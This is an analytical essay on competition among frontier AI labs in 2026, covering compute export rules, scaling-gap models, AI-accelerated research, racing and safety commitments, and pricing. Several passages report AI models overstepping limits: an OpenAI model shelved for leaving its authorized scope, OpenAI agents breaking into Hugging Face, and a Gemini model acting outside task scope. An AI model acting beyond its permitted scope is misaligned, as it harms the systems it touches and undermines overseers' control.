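The United States has required licences to ship Nvidia's H100 chips to China since 2022. Chinese developers could still use the chips without a licence by renting them in data centres abroad, because this didn't involve importing them. A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for such rentals above roughly 750 H100s.

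That threshold is low for a flagship model. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a developer might get 40% of that in practice. At that rate, 750 H100s would need about seven months for a training run the size of Kimi K2.5's and about seven years for one the size of GPT-5's.

The Business Times reports that Moonshot is particularly exposed to the rule because it rents its training compute and prefers foreign providers. A person familiar with its operations said that the usual gap between its major releases could grow from six months to 12 or more if it lost all access to foreign compute, which could delay Kimi K4 until the middle of 2027. The rule could also delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to one of the newspaper's sources on that company.

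By early December, the rule had not caused either delay. GLM-5.5 was already late when the rule took effect, and Kimi K4 was not due until January 2027 on Moonshot's usual schedule. Moonshot's estimate also assumes that it loses all its foreign compute. Existing providers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and the Commerce Department will consider each request separately, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Moonshot has been looking for more capacity in Europe.

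Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that defences against distillation should fairly soon slow post-training, and with it the updates released between flagship models. He expects limits on rented chips to mostly affect the large pre-training runs for new flagships. If he is right, it is too early for the November rule to have had much effect on released models.

Chinese chips are the main alternative to Nvidia's, but they are still much weaker. Tom's Hardware gives Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT a peak speed of 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, a twenty-fifth of the figure for Nvidia's Rubin R200. Training is harder than running a finished model because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks. In August 2025 DeepSeek delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025).

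Z.ai and DeepSeek have since worked with Huawei on systems for its chips, while Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on Nvidia chips abroad. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that 2027 would be critical for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs. Chan expects the gap with the leading American models to widen in the near term, but thinks moving to domestic chips could eventually make Chinese developers less vulnerable to such restrictions.

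## What would make the gaps narrow or widen from here?

The gaps would narrow if additional computing power improved models less and less. They would widen if the leading labs' models sped up those labs' own research more than other labs' research. The gaps could also narrow on some measures while widening on others.

### Why a tenth of the compute might be enough

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that models trained on small budgets will end up nearly as good as the best ones. They start from loss, where lower means better prediction of text. It falls towards a floor as training compute grows:

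L = E + A × C^(−α)

E is the floor, and C is effective compute, meaning training compute multiplied by the gains from better methods. The paper uses E = 1.7, A = 1,070 and α = 0.155. Suppose one developer always has a tenth of another's effective compute:

| Leader's effective compute (FLOP) | Leader's loss | Follower's loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 1.904 | 1.991 | 0.087 |
| 10²⁶ | 1.800 | 1.843 | 0.043 |
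| 10²⁸ | 1.749 | 1.770 | 0.021 |

The follower is always 43% further above the floor than the leader, but the gap between them halves with every hundredfold increase in effective compute because both are approaching the floor. At the growth rates in the paper (fivefold a year for training compute and 2.8-fold for methods), each halving takes about 21 months.

The follower in the paper is much poorer than this one. Its training budget stays at $1,000, while the leader's starts at the same amount and grows 3.6-fold every year. With the paper's figures, the gap in loss peaks after a little over three years. After ten years the leader spends more than 300,000 times as much as the follower, but the gap is less than half its peak.

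A loss gap of 0.02 may not be small, though. Gundlach and colleagues consider an ideal observer who sees the probability that each model gives to every token of a human text. To decide which model predicts better, with a 5% chance of error, the observer needs a number of tokens equal to about 2.65 divided by the gap, which is 30 for the first row of the table and 126 for the last. The last row requires about four times as much text, but 126 tokens is still only a paragraph. A model can produce many thousands of tokens during a long programming task, so a tiny disadvantage on each one could add up to failure.

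The paper's data are mixed. By May 2025, models that cost between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens had come much closer to the best models on MMLU-Pro, but that test was nearly saturated. When Gundlach and colleagues compared models by parameter count instead of price, the gap seemed constant or growing.

They are unsure whether the formula, which describes a model learning to imitate a fixed body of human text, also holds for reinforcement learning or for training data that models generate. Those techniques have driven much of the progress since late 2024.

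### The same two developers, measured by task length

All three authors later contributed to *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), in which the conclusion depends on the measure. They call a measure "meek" if the gap on it eventually disappears even though the leader's compute grows at a faster exponential rate, and "mighty" otherwise. They prove that every measure with an upper limit is meek, including any test scored out of 100%. A measure without an upper limit is generally meek only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. A hundredfold increase in compute, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP, raises that double logarithm by just 2%.

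The length of task that a model can complete has no upper limit. Suppose a task has n steps and the model has the same small chance ε of failing at each. It completes the whole task with probability (1 − ε)^n, so the longest task it completes half the time has about 0.69/ε steps. If ε falls in proportion to the part of the loss above the floor, then halving that part doubles the task length. Here are the same two developers again, with an invented starting point of ten hours for the leader:

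| Leader's effective compute (FLOP) | Gap in loss | Leader's task length | Follower's task length | Gap in task length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 0.087 | 10 hours | 7 hours | 3 hours |
| 10²⁶ | 0.043 | 20 hours | 14 hours | 6 hours |
| 10²⁸ | 0.021 | 42 hours | 29 hours | 13 hours |

The leader's tasks are always 1.43 times as long, so the difference in length grows as tasks get longer. The true ratio may be much larger. By the rough rules given earlier, ten times as much compute adds about 9 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and every five points double the task length, so a lab with ten times the compute would handle tasks about 3.5 times as long.

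At the paper's growth rates, the follower reaches any given level of effective compute ten and a half months after the leader, so its lag in months is the same whether results are measured by loss or by task length. For the follower with the fixed $1,000 budget, the lag grows by five to six months every year, so this "meek" developer falls further behind in time even as its loss converges with the leader's.

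Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with METR's data on task length. Both developers start level with GPT-4 in March 2023, and the follower then moves along the same curve at 55% of the leader's speed. Their published code gives these values:

| Start of year | Leader's task length | Follower's task length | Leader's success on one-hour tasks | Follower's success on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
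| 2027 | 9 hours | 1.2 hours | 87% | 53% |
| 2030 | 318 hours | 8 hours | 99% | 86% |

In stylized estimates, which are not forecasts, the gap in success on one-hour tasks falls by more than half between 2027 and 2030, while the gap in task length grows about fortyfold. The real frontier has moved faster than in these estimates. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR found in 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview could already work for at least 16 hours.

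Fogelson and colleagues leave the choice of measure open because it depends on what people need. A programmer who checks an agent's work every hour wants each hour's work to be correct. Success can't exceed 100%, so the cheaper model will eventually be good enough. For a programmer who wants to hand over the longest possible project, the leader's model will always be worth more. Both kinds of measure apply to chess, where any cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion but the strongest programs may still be improving against each other.

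The same distinction affects how much regulators can achieve by restricting compute. If a model becomes dangerous once it can guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, then developers with small budgets will eventually reach that threshold too, and restricting their compute only delays them. If the danger depends on how many targets an attacker can hit or how quickly the attacker can outmanoeuvre a defender, limits on compute could preserve a lead for much longer. So a regulator has to decide which harm it wants to prevent before it can say whether the gap is closing.

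These results describe the long run. On a bounded measure, the gap usually grows before it shrinks, so for several years it can look just like a gap on an unbounded measure.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Suppose a leader is three months ahead, and for a year AI helps it progress at 1.5 times the normal pace and its follower at 1.25 times. The leader makes 18 months of normal progress and the follower makes 15, so the lead grows from three months of normal progress to six. At the ECI's recent pace of 14 points a year, the lead grows from 3.5 points to 7.

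The lag grows much less, from three months to four, because the leader now makes six months of normal progress in four. If both labs had progressed at 1.5 times the normal pace, the score gap would have stayed the same and the lag would have fallen to two months. So a short lag would be poor evidence that AI-assisted research isn't widening the capability gap between the labs.

The labs report that their models already do a lot of this research. In a September 2026 post, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. The figure also doesn't measure how much faster the work goes.

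AI can speed up coding much more than it speeds up research as a whole. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If coding took half of all research time and became eight times as fast, research overall would be only about 1.8 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at the company.

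METR (2026) was unconvinced by an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them. But METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. In the example above, partial automation is enough to double the lead.

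### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. This depends on a loop in which better methods make models more capable, those models add to research effort, and more research effort produces better methods. In their rough calibration, methods that are 1% more efficient add 0.065 ECI points, and 1% more research effort eventually makes methods 1% more efficient. The loop sustains itself if those 0.065 points add at least 1% to research effort, which means each full point must add at least about 15%.

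They estimate that the real figure has been about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which works out to 9% per point over those 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% per point. But the benefit per point has probably been rising, so an average since early 2025 may understate the current figure.

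The 15% threshold is uncertain too. It is based on an estimate, from comparing models across the whole industry, that ten times as much compute adds about 15 ECI points. The Llama families used in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* suggest about 9 points, which would raise the threshold to about 26% per point and leave the loop much further from sustaining itself.

The threshold also determines whether a head start shrinks or grows. Suppose two labs in this model have the same staff and computing power, but one has better methods. Below the threshold, the leader's methods improve by a smaller percentage each year than the follower's, so its lead in methods shrinks. The leader has already made the easier discoveries, and its better AI model doesn't help enough to compensate. Above the threshold, the lead grows, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in skill between companies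 could then become large differences in capability.

If 9% is about right, AI assistance alone would slow a follower's catch-up but not reverse it. To pull away as in the earlier example, the leader would need some other advantage, such as more computing power or better use of its models. It may well get more computing power, since a better model brings in revenue to buy chips whether or not AI does any research.

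A lead can also grow for a while and then stop. AI is likely to help most with improvements that are easy to check, such as making software run faster, but some of these can only go so far. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. The first lab to reach that limit loses this advantage when the others reach it too.

Forecasters have disagreed about how likely a large acceleration is. In August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20%, and superforecasters 8%, that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic put the chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60%. Clark was answering a different question and had seen nine more months of progress.

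### Forces that could work either way

If every developer's compute grew more slowly, the score gap would stay about the same and the lag would lengthen. With methods improving sixfold a year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would be 11 months behind if both developers' training compute doubled each year, compared with the eight months calculated earlier for fivefold growth. The gap would close if the leader alone slowed down. If its training compute doubled each year while the follower's still grew fivefold, the two would have equal compute after two and a half years. A slowdown in compute might also slow improvements in methods, since many of them depend on larger training runs or on experiments that need a lot of compute.

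Limits on the supply of chips, power and money could cause such a slowdown. Cunningham and colleagues say developers cancelled at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. According to The Decoder, Anthropic thinks energy and chip shortages are unlikely to stall progress, because progress shows no sign of flattening so far. A shortage would narrow the gap if it stopped the leaders from expanding while smaller developers continued to grow, but would widen it if the leaders had already reserved most of the supply or could outbid everyone else.

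A lab may also keep its best model for internal use. Its researchers could then work with a model that rivals can't use, and nobody outside could distill it. This would widen the gap between the labs' best models, even if the gap between their public models stayed the same or narrowed. Secrecy doesn't necessarily preserve a lead forever, since Fogelson and colleagues' result for bounded measures still holds as long as some progress in methods or chips reaches everyone. If labs do sell their best models, smaller developers can use them too. Anthropic imagines companies of 100 people doing the work of 10,000 or more, and a lab that is behind could just as easily be one of them.

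These observations would help to show which forces are at work:

| Force | What would show it | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to compute | Followers close the score gap on tests that are far from saturated, without gaining on the leader in compute | Kimi K3, the best open-weight model in Epoch AI's September 2026 data, was 5.2 ECI points behind the leader |
| AI research that favours the leader | One lab gains much more than 14 ECI points a year over several releases, while rivals with similar compute do not | OpenAI and Anthropic were level at about 174 in November 2026 |
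| Self-sustaining feedback | A controlled trial finds that research productivity rises by at least 15% for each ECI point | About 9%, based on staff estimates |
| Slower growth of compute | The largest training runs grow less than fivefold a year, and the ECI record is well below 181 in late May 2027 | A record of about 174 in November, rising by 14 points a year |
| Limited supply | Widening: the leading labs' share of the world's computing power rises along with chip prices. Narrowing: leaders postpone large runs while followers stay on schedule | The five leading labs used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 |
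| Models kept for internal use | The time between a lab's first internal use of a model and its release grows | OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months |

Outsiders can see the ECI scores, but the labs hold most of the other data. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their methods are improving, how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running models, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. The ideal experiment would give teams random amounts of staff and computing power, but this would be expensive. A much cheaper substitute is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

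## Does a small lead make labs take more risks?

A lab whose rival is only weeks behind has little time to test a model before the rival overtakes it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a developer that delays a release for extra testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors. It is much harder to establish whether labs cut precautions when their lead shrinks, and most work on the question is theoretical.

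### How much safety a lead can buy

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The enmity between teams, e, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

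Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is Δ ahead of the second team. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by going just below s − Δ. Winning at that level is worth about s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). So it has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which means s ≤ Δ/e

The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, or full safety if its lead is at least e.

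Suppose that dropping every precaution would save a team ten months (an invented figure) and that e = 0.5. A leader two months ahead has Δ = 0.2 and can keep a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. The second team would have to lower its own safety to 0.2 to win, and winning would then be worth no more to it than the leader's victory. A leader five months ahead can keep full safety, but with e = 1 it would need a ten-month lead to do so.

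The paper's formulas also give the average chance of disaster before anyone knows who is ahead. These values assume that capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2:

| Teams and enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
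| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams, more enmity and more information about each other's capabilities all usually raise the risk here. With more teams, the top two are usually closer together. Information is harmful because a team that knows it has a close rival has a strong reason to cut precautions. But when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters much more than precautions, extra teams make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat many rivals. When enmity and the importance of skill are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capabilities than only their own.

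Enmity is the easiest of these factors to change. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model with a promise to share extreme profits, which would make losing the race less bad for the losers.

Taken literally, the model predicts that two exactly level labs will take no precautions. OpenAI and Anthropic were about level in September 2026, yet OpenAI shelved a new AI system that month. The prediction fails because the model leaves out too much. It assumes a single race with a single prize, whereas a lab that loses first place today can regain it in a few weeks. It gives precautions no commercial value, although customers may prefer an AI system that does what they ask. It also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, however reckless the other labs are.

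### What changes when labs can react to each other

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change their speed at any time and respond to each other's past actions. Safety research advances at its own steady pace. Once the more advanced firm's capability gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

Whether the firms race or keep to the pace of safety research depends on how dangerous racing is. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own development raises its profit, β the rate at which its rival's development lowers it, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of a firm's top speed. If the hazard (the rate at which disasters occur) is constant once capability is ahead of safety, there are two thresholds:

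- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and no agreement to go slower can last.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both stable, so the result depends on what each firm expects of the other.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and racing forever isn't.

One of the paper's examples uses α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, which puts the thresholds at 0.5 and 1. With time measured in years, two evenly matched firms that race see their profits grow 2.7-fold annually. They would keep racing unless the chance of disaster reached 39% a year, and racing would remain stable up to 63%. These thresholds are high partly because the firms in the model care only about their own profits. If they also counted some of the harm to other people, they would slow down at lower risks.

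In this model, a leader can stop and wait for its rival to catch up, and both then advance at the pace of safety research. In the same example, a leader whose rival will race regardless earns 0.3448 by racing and 0.3396 by waiting first, so it races. If the rival would slow down after drawing level, the leader does better by waiting. A wider gap makes immediate waiting less attractive, because the leader must wait longer and give up more profit. A small lead therefore makes restraint easier here, which is almost the reverse of what Armstrong and colleagues found.

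The two papers also seem to disagree about information. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy makes pacing harder because a firm can speed up internally and build a lead before its rival finds out. With the values above and the discount rate from the paper's examples, pacing at a hazard of 0.6 is stable only if new capability becomes public within about a month, while at a hazard of 0.9 it can take seven months. Both papers can be right, because teams that choose their safety level only once use information to decide how much safety to give up, whereas firms that interact repeatedly can use it to catch a rival that breaks an agreement.

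More transparency can still backfire. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier model, assumes that a firm can't restart after it stops and that each firm suspects its rival might never stop. If trust is low, both firms race until disaster. If trust is moderate, they may stop early, but faster detection can at first undo this because each firm would rather wait for its rival to stop first. Stopping early becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough.

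The answer also depends on how much the first lab to arrive is assumed to gain. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes that being ahead improves a lab's chance of winning without guaranteeing it. A lab with a one-year lead over two evenly matched rivals has a 55% chance of the prize. In Gan's main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing labs, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. If a head start were worth half as much in the contest, the risk with three labs would fall to 49%.

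Gan took the 75% assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the value of a head start so that labs would race at an assumed speed. The comparisons are therefore more informative than the absolute numbers. They suggest that closely matched labs are much less dangerous if customers can easily move to a later model, because labs then lose less by arriving second. But all the labs in Gan's main scenario are equally capable, so that scenario can't directly show the effect of a larger lead.

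### How people behave in a race

There is some experimental evidence, but it comes from volunteers rather than companies. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 338 people for a game of at least five rounds. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate reward. Each Unsafe choice increased the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

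The results supported neither preregistered hypothesis. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. The clearest result, from exploratory analyses, was that players chose Unsafe more often after their opponent had done so. These analyses also found that players chose it more often when they were behind, but this effect was statistically weak, with a p-value of 0.048 in one version of the analysis and 0.113 in another.

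The game also made Unsafe choices dangerous only to the player who made them, as did *To regulate or not* (2019), an earlier model of a race over many rounds. A reckless lab could harm everyone, so the experiment leaves out a large part of the problem. If labs did behave like these players, a wide gap would make the leader more careful and the followers less careful. Whether that is safer overall depends on how much damage a follower's model can do.

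### What the labs have promised

Anthropic takes the size of its lead into account in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that earlier versions committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, still had an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

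Anthropic argues in its policy that if one developer pauses alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

An Anthropic employee who had pushed for the change defended it in the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. A commenter on the post objected that the old text had stated clearly when Anthropic would pause, with no condition about rivals. The objection is fair. Anthropic's freedom to withdraw the promise didn't make it conditional, and outsiders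 could plan around it while it stood.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, it makes sense for a single lab to be more cautious when its lead is larger. But if every lab paused only when it had a significant lead, no lab would pause while they were level, however dangerous their models had become. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, no lab has taken the lead from another by more than three points since September 2024, so labs would rarely have met this condition on public scores. Labs could avoid this problem by promising to pause if their rivals also pause, provided each lab could check what the others were doing.

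OpenAI and Google DeepMind have clauses that depend on rivals' safeguards rather than on who is ahead, so even a lab with a large lead could use them. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first announce the change and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, the company's adoption of some measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

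### What a delay cost OpenAI

In autumn 2026 OpenAI shelved a flagship model, GPT-6.1 Astra, while its rivals went ahead. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October but shelved it because it didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI released its next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, two to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 Astra had been due.

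The cost in rank was small and brief. OpenAI had shared first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in September, before Google and then Anthropic passed it. The scores in Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026), all from the same version of the index, show where this left OpenAI:

| Model | Lab | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 65 |
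| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 62 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 60 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | about 57 |

GPT-6.2 Astra moved OpenAI from third place, about eight points behind Anthropic, to second, three points behind. If the shelved model fell between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra in capability, it might have kept OpenAI in first place for a few weeks, but it probably wouldn't have beaten Fable 5.2, because even its successor didn't.

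A loss of revenue is harder to detect. OpenAI's third-quarter figure of about $10 billion ends in September, before the delay could have affected sales. Anthropic was the rival most likely to gain, so its figures offer an indirect check. Its run rate grew by 14% in October, close to the average monthly growth of nearly 14% in its quarterly revenue between the second and third quarters. So there is no sign that customers rushed from OpenAI to Anthropic in the first month. But Anthropic already had more demand than it could supply, so some customers who wanted to switch may have had to wait. The effect on OpenAI's user numbers is unknown. A fair estimate would need weekly data from October and November, and even those would reflect OpenAI's other changes as well as the delay. OpenAI released the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol in the meantime, and its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced 20% lower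 token prices for the new Astra.

The episode does show that a lab with no lead can hold back a model it could have sold, but it is much weaker evidence of how competition affects caution in general. A model that exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, so OpenAI may have had commercial reasons to wait. It was also under unusual scrutiny because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Competition may also have shortened the delay. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber risk, and it was the company's first public model with a "High" rating for AI self-improvement, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters in response, but outsiders can't tell whether it would have tested for longer if Google and Anthropic hadn't just passed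 it.

There is clearer evidence that rivals can speed up a release. Google took the lead with Gemini 3 in November 2025, and OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 about three weeks later. Storyboard18's *OpenAI fast-tracks GPT-5.2 launch after internal ‘code red’* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had paused less important projects and moved their teams to improving the company's models. The added staff explain at least some of the speed without any cut in safety testing, so although OpenAI hurried, this case doesn't show that it took more risk.

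### Would a larger lead be safer?

The case for a large lead is that it gives a lab time that no agreement with rivals can guarantee. Anthropic may have used a lead this way in spring 2026, when it waited two months between disclosing Claude Mythos Preview and releasing a version with safeguards for general use. That wait would have hurt Anthropic's competitive position much more if a rival had been about to launch an equally strong model.

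But a lab with a large lead won't necessarily use it to make its models safer. In *Racing to Ruin*, even a firm with no active rival keeps developing until the extra profit no longer justifies the risk to itself. It ignores the harm to everyone else. A large lead removes the fear of being overtaken, but the lab still earns more by releasing sooner.

A large lead also gives one company a great deal of power. If that company's safety tests are wrong, nobody else has an equally strong model that could help find the mistake. Governments and customers that dislike its decisions have no equally good alternative, and the company can use its profits to extend its lead. Closely matched labs can at least compare results, hire each other's critics and give customers an alternative. They can also credibly offer to slow down together, because neither has to give up much.

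Whether they would accept such an offer depends on trust and on what they can see. Fudenberg and Koh recount that an interviewer at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach.

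In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement urging the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. In September, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support. Critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies.

The labs have done far less than this. Стандарт's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара* describes a two-week pause at OpenAI in the summer, during which the company stopped reinforcement learning on models meant for release while it strengthened its security and monitoring. OpenAI said it would slow down again if it couldn't ensure enough control. It paused, and later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, in response to its own problems. Google and Anthropic launched stronger flagships while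 OpenAI held its model back, though they had probably planned those launches well before.

On 29 September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary and sets no limit on speed. Gan concludes that it won't slow the race. He estimates that if one of three labs slowed to the best common pace, its rivals would reduce the share of their computing power used for research only from 50% to 35%. By this estimate, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that a rule binding all three would achieve.

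Gan also argues that a voluntary pledge on speed wouldn't hold, because each lab would gain by breaking it. But labs in that model choose one research share and keep to it, so they can't punish a rival that cheats. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the threat of a renewed race can hold an agreement together if the danger is great enough and cheating is discovered quickly. Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a lab and follow its unreleased models, matter mainly because they could help expose cheating quickly. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to them on its own in September and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. They would help rivals trust each other only if some of their findings reached the other labs. The accord's audits don't have to meet that condition, because the companies aren't required to publish the results.

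## What follows for competition and safety if the labs' models differ or stay alike?

If the labs' models stay alike, competition pushes prices down, whereas labs with different models can charge more for what only they offer. Similar models are also worse than different ones at catching each other's mistakes. The number of labs at the frontier affects how many firms a safety rule reaches.

### Why similar models push prices down

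Suppose two labs sell identical models that each cost $2 per million tokens to run (an invented figure). If one charges $10, the other can win all its customers by charging $9, and both have a reason to keep undercutting until the price is near $2. At that price, neither lab earns back what it spent on research and training. Anthropic, for example, would not recover most of its compute and infrastructure spending, since only 27% of that spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving paying customers.

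Prices fell in 2026. In July Meta charged $4.25 per million output tokens for Muse Spark 1.1, less than xAI's already cheap Grok 4.5. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 API pricing squeezes OpenAI and Anthropic* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic depend on high margins, while Meta can fund its AI work from other businesses. In October OpenAI released a mid-tier model, GPT-6.1 Terra, at half its predecessor's price. PYMNTS described this as OpenAI's answer to Gemini 4 Carbon, although Terra came out two days before Google announced Carbon. Lower prices alone don't prove that the models have become interchangeable, because the cost of running them also falls.

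A lab can escape some of this pressure by offering something its rivals don't. Meta's Muse Ember competes on cost, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. Mint's *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Ember AI model* (2026) reports that Ember scored 36 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, level with Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5. But the two aren't close substitutes for every buyer. Ember scored 37.8% to Haiku's 13.9% on AutomationBench, the business-workflow test, while Haiku led 34.9% to 27.2% on a test of whether code is good enough to add to a real project. Customers who follow Meta's recommendation to use a larger model only for planning buy fewer tokens from that expensive model, whichever lab makes it.

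Google has emphasised security repair and reliability. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026) reports that, according to the company, Carbon wrote secure code more than twice as often as the previous Gemini, made about half as many unsupported claims and took 26% fewer actions outside the scope of its task.

OpenAI's models also differ in who can use them and what OpenAI permits them to do, as well as in skill. GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, is a version of GPT-6 Astra trained to find and exploit software flaws. Only approved security customers can use it. It completed 95% of one set of attack tasks, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). Astra refused all of those tasks, even in the version for approved defenders.

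### Would specialisation ease the race?

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all specialised in the same dangerous field, finding security flaws. If each led a different field, each would have a larger lead and less reason to hurry. Between April and November 2026, the three labs announced at least six models that they promoted for finding such flaws. When Google announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber in July, Quartz (2026) relayed CNBC's view that it could help Google narrow the gap with Anthropic's Mythos. By September, according to SiliconANGLE, Google's next version scored 86.2% on CyberGym, a test of spotting vulnerabilities, compared with 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5 and 83.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

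On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws, Google's Carbon scored 54.8% in October. Eight days later, OpenAI reported 48.5% for GPT-6 Cyber, up from 32.1% for the version released in August. Google tested Carbon without guardrails and each company reported its own result, so the six-point difference may not mean much. OpenAI's 16-point gain in three months is better evidence that the labs are competing at a fast pace.

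A lab that wants the best security model still has a reason to build the best general model, because it can build the security model from the general one. OpenAI built GPT-6 Cyber from Astra, and Google built its smaller security models from its general-purpose Flash models.

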